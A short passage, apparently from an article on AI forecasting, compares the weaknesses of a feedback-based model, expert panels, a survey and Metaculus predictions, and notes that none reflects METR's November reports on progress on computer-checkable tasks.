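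The methods also have different weaknesses. A model such as AI Futures' has explicit assumptions that others can test, but small changes in the rate of feedback move its dates by years. Panels can allow for obstacles that no benchmark measures, but they may be slow to react. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its survey took place in April and May, and the Metaculus figures date from July, so neither reflects METR's November reports. Those reports are a good reason to expect faster progress on tasks a computer can check, but a much weaker reason to bring forward the date for every occupation.
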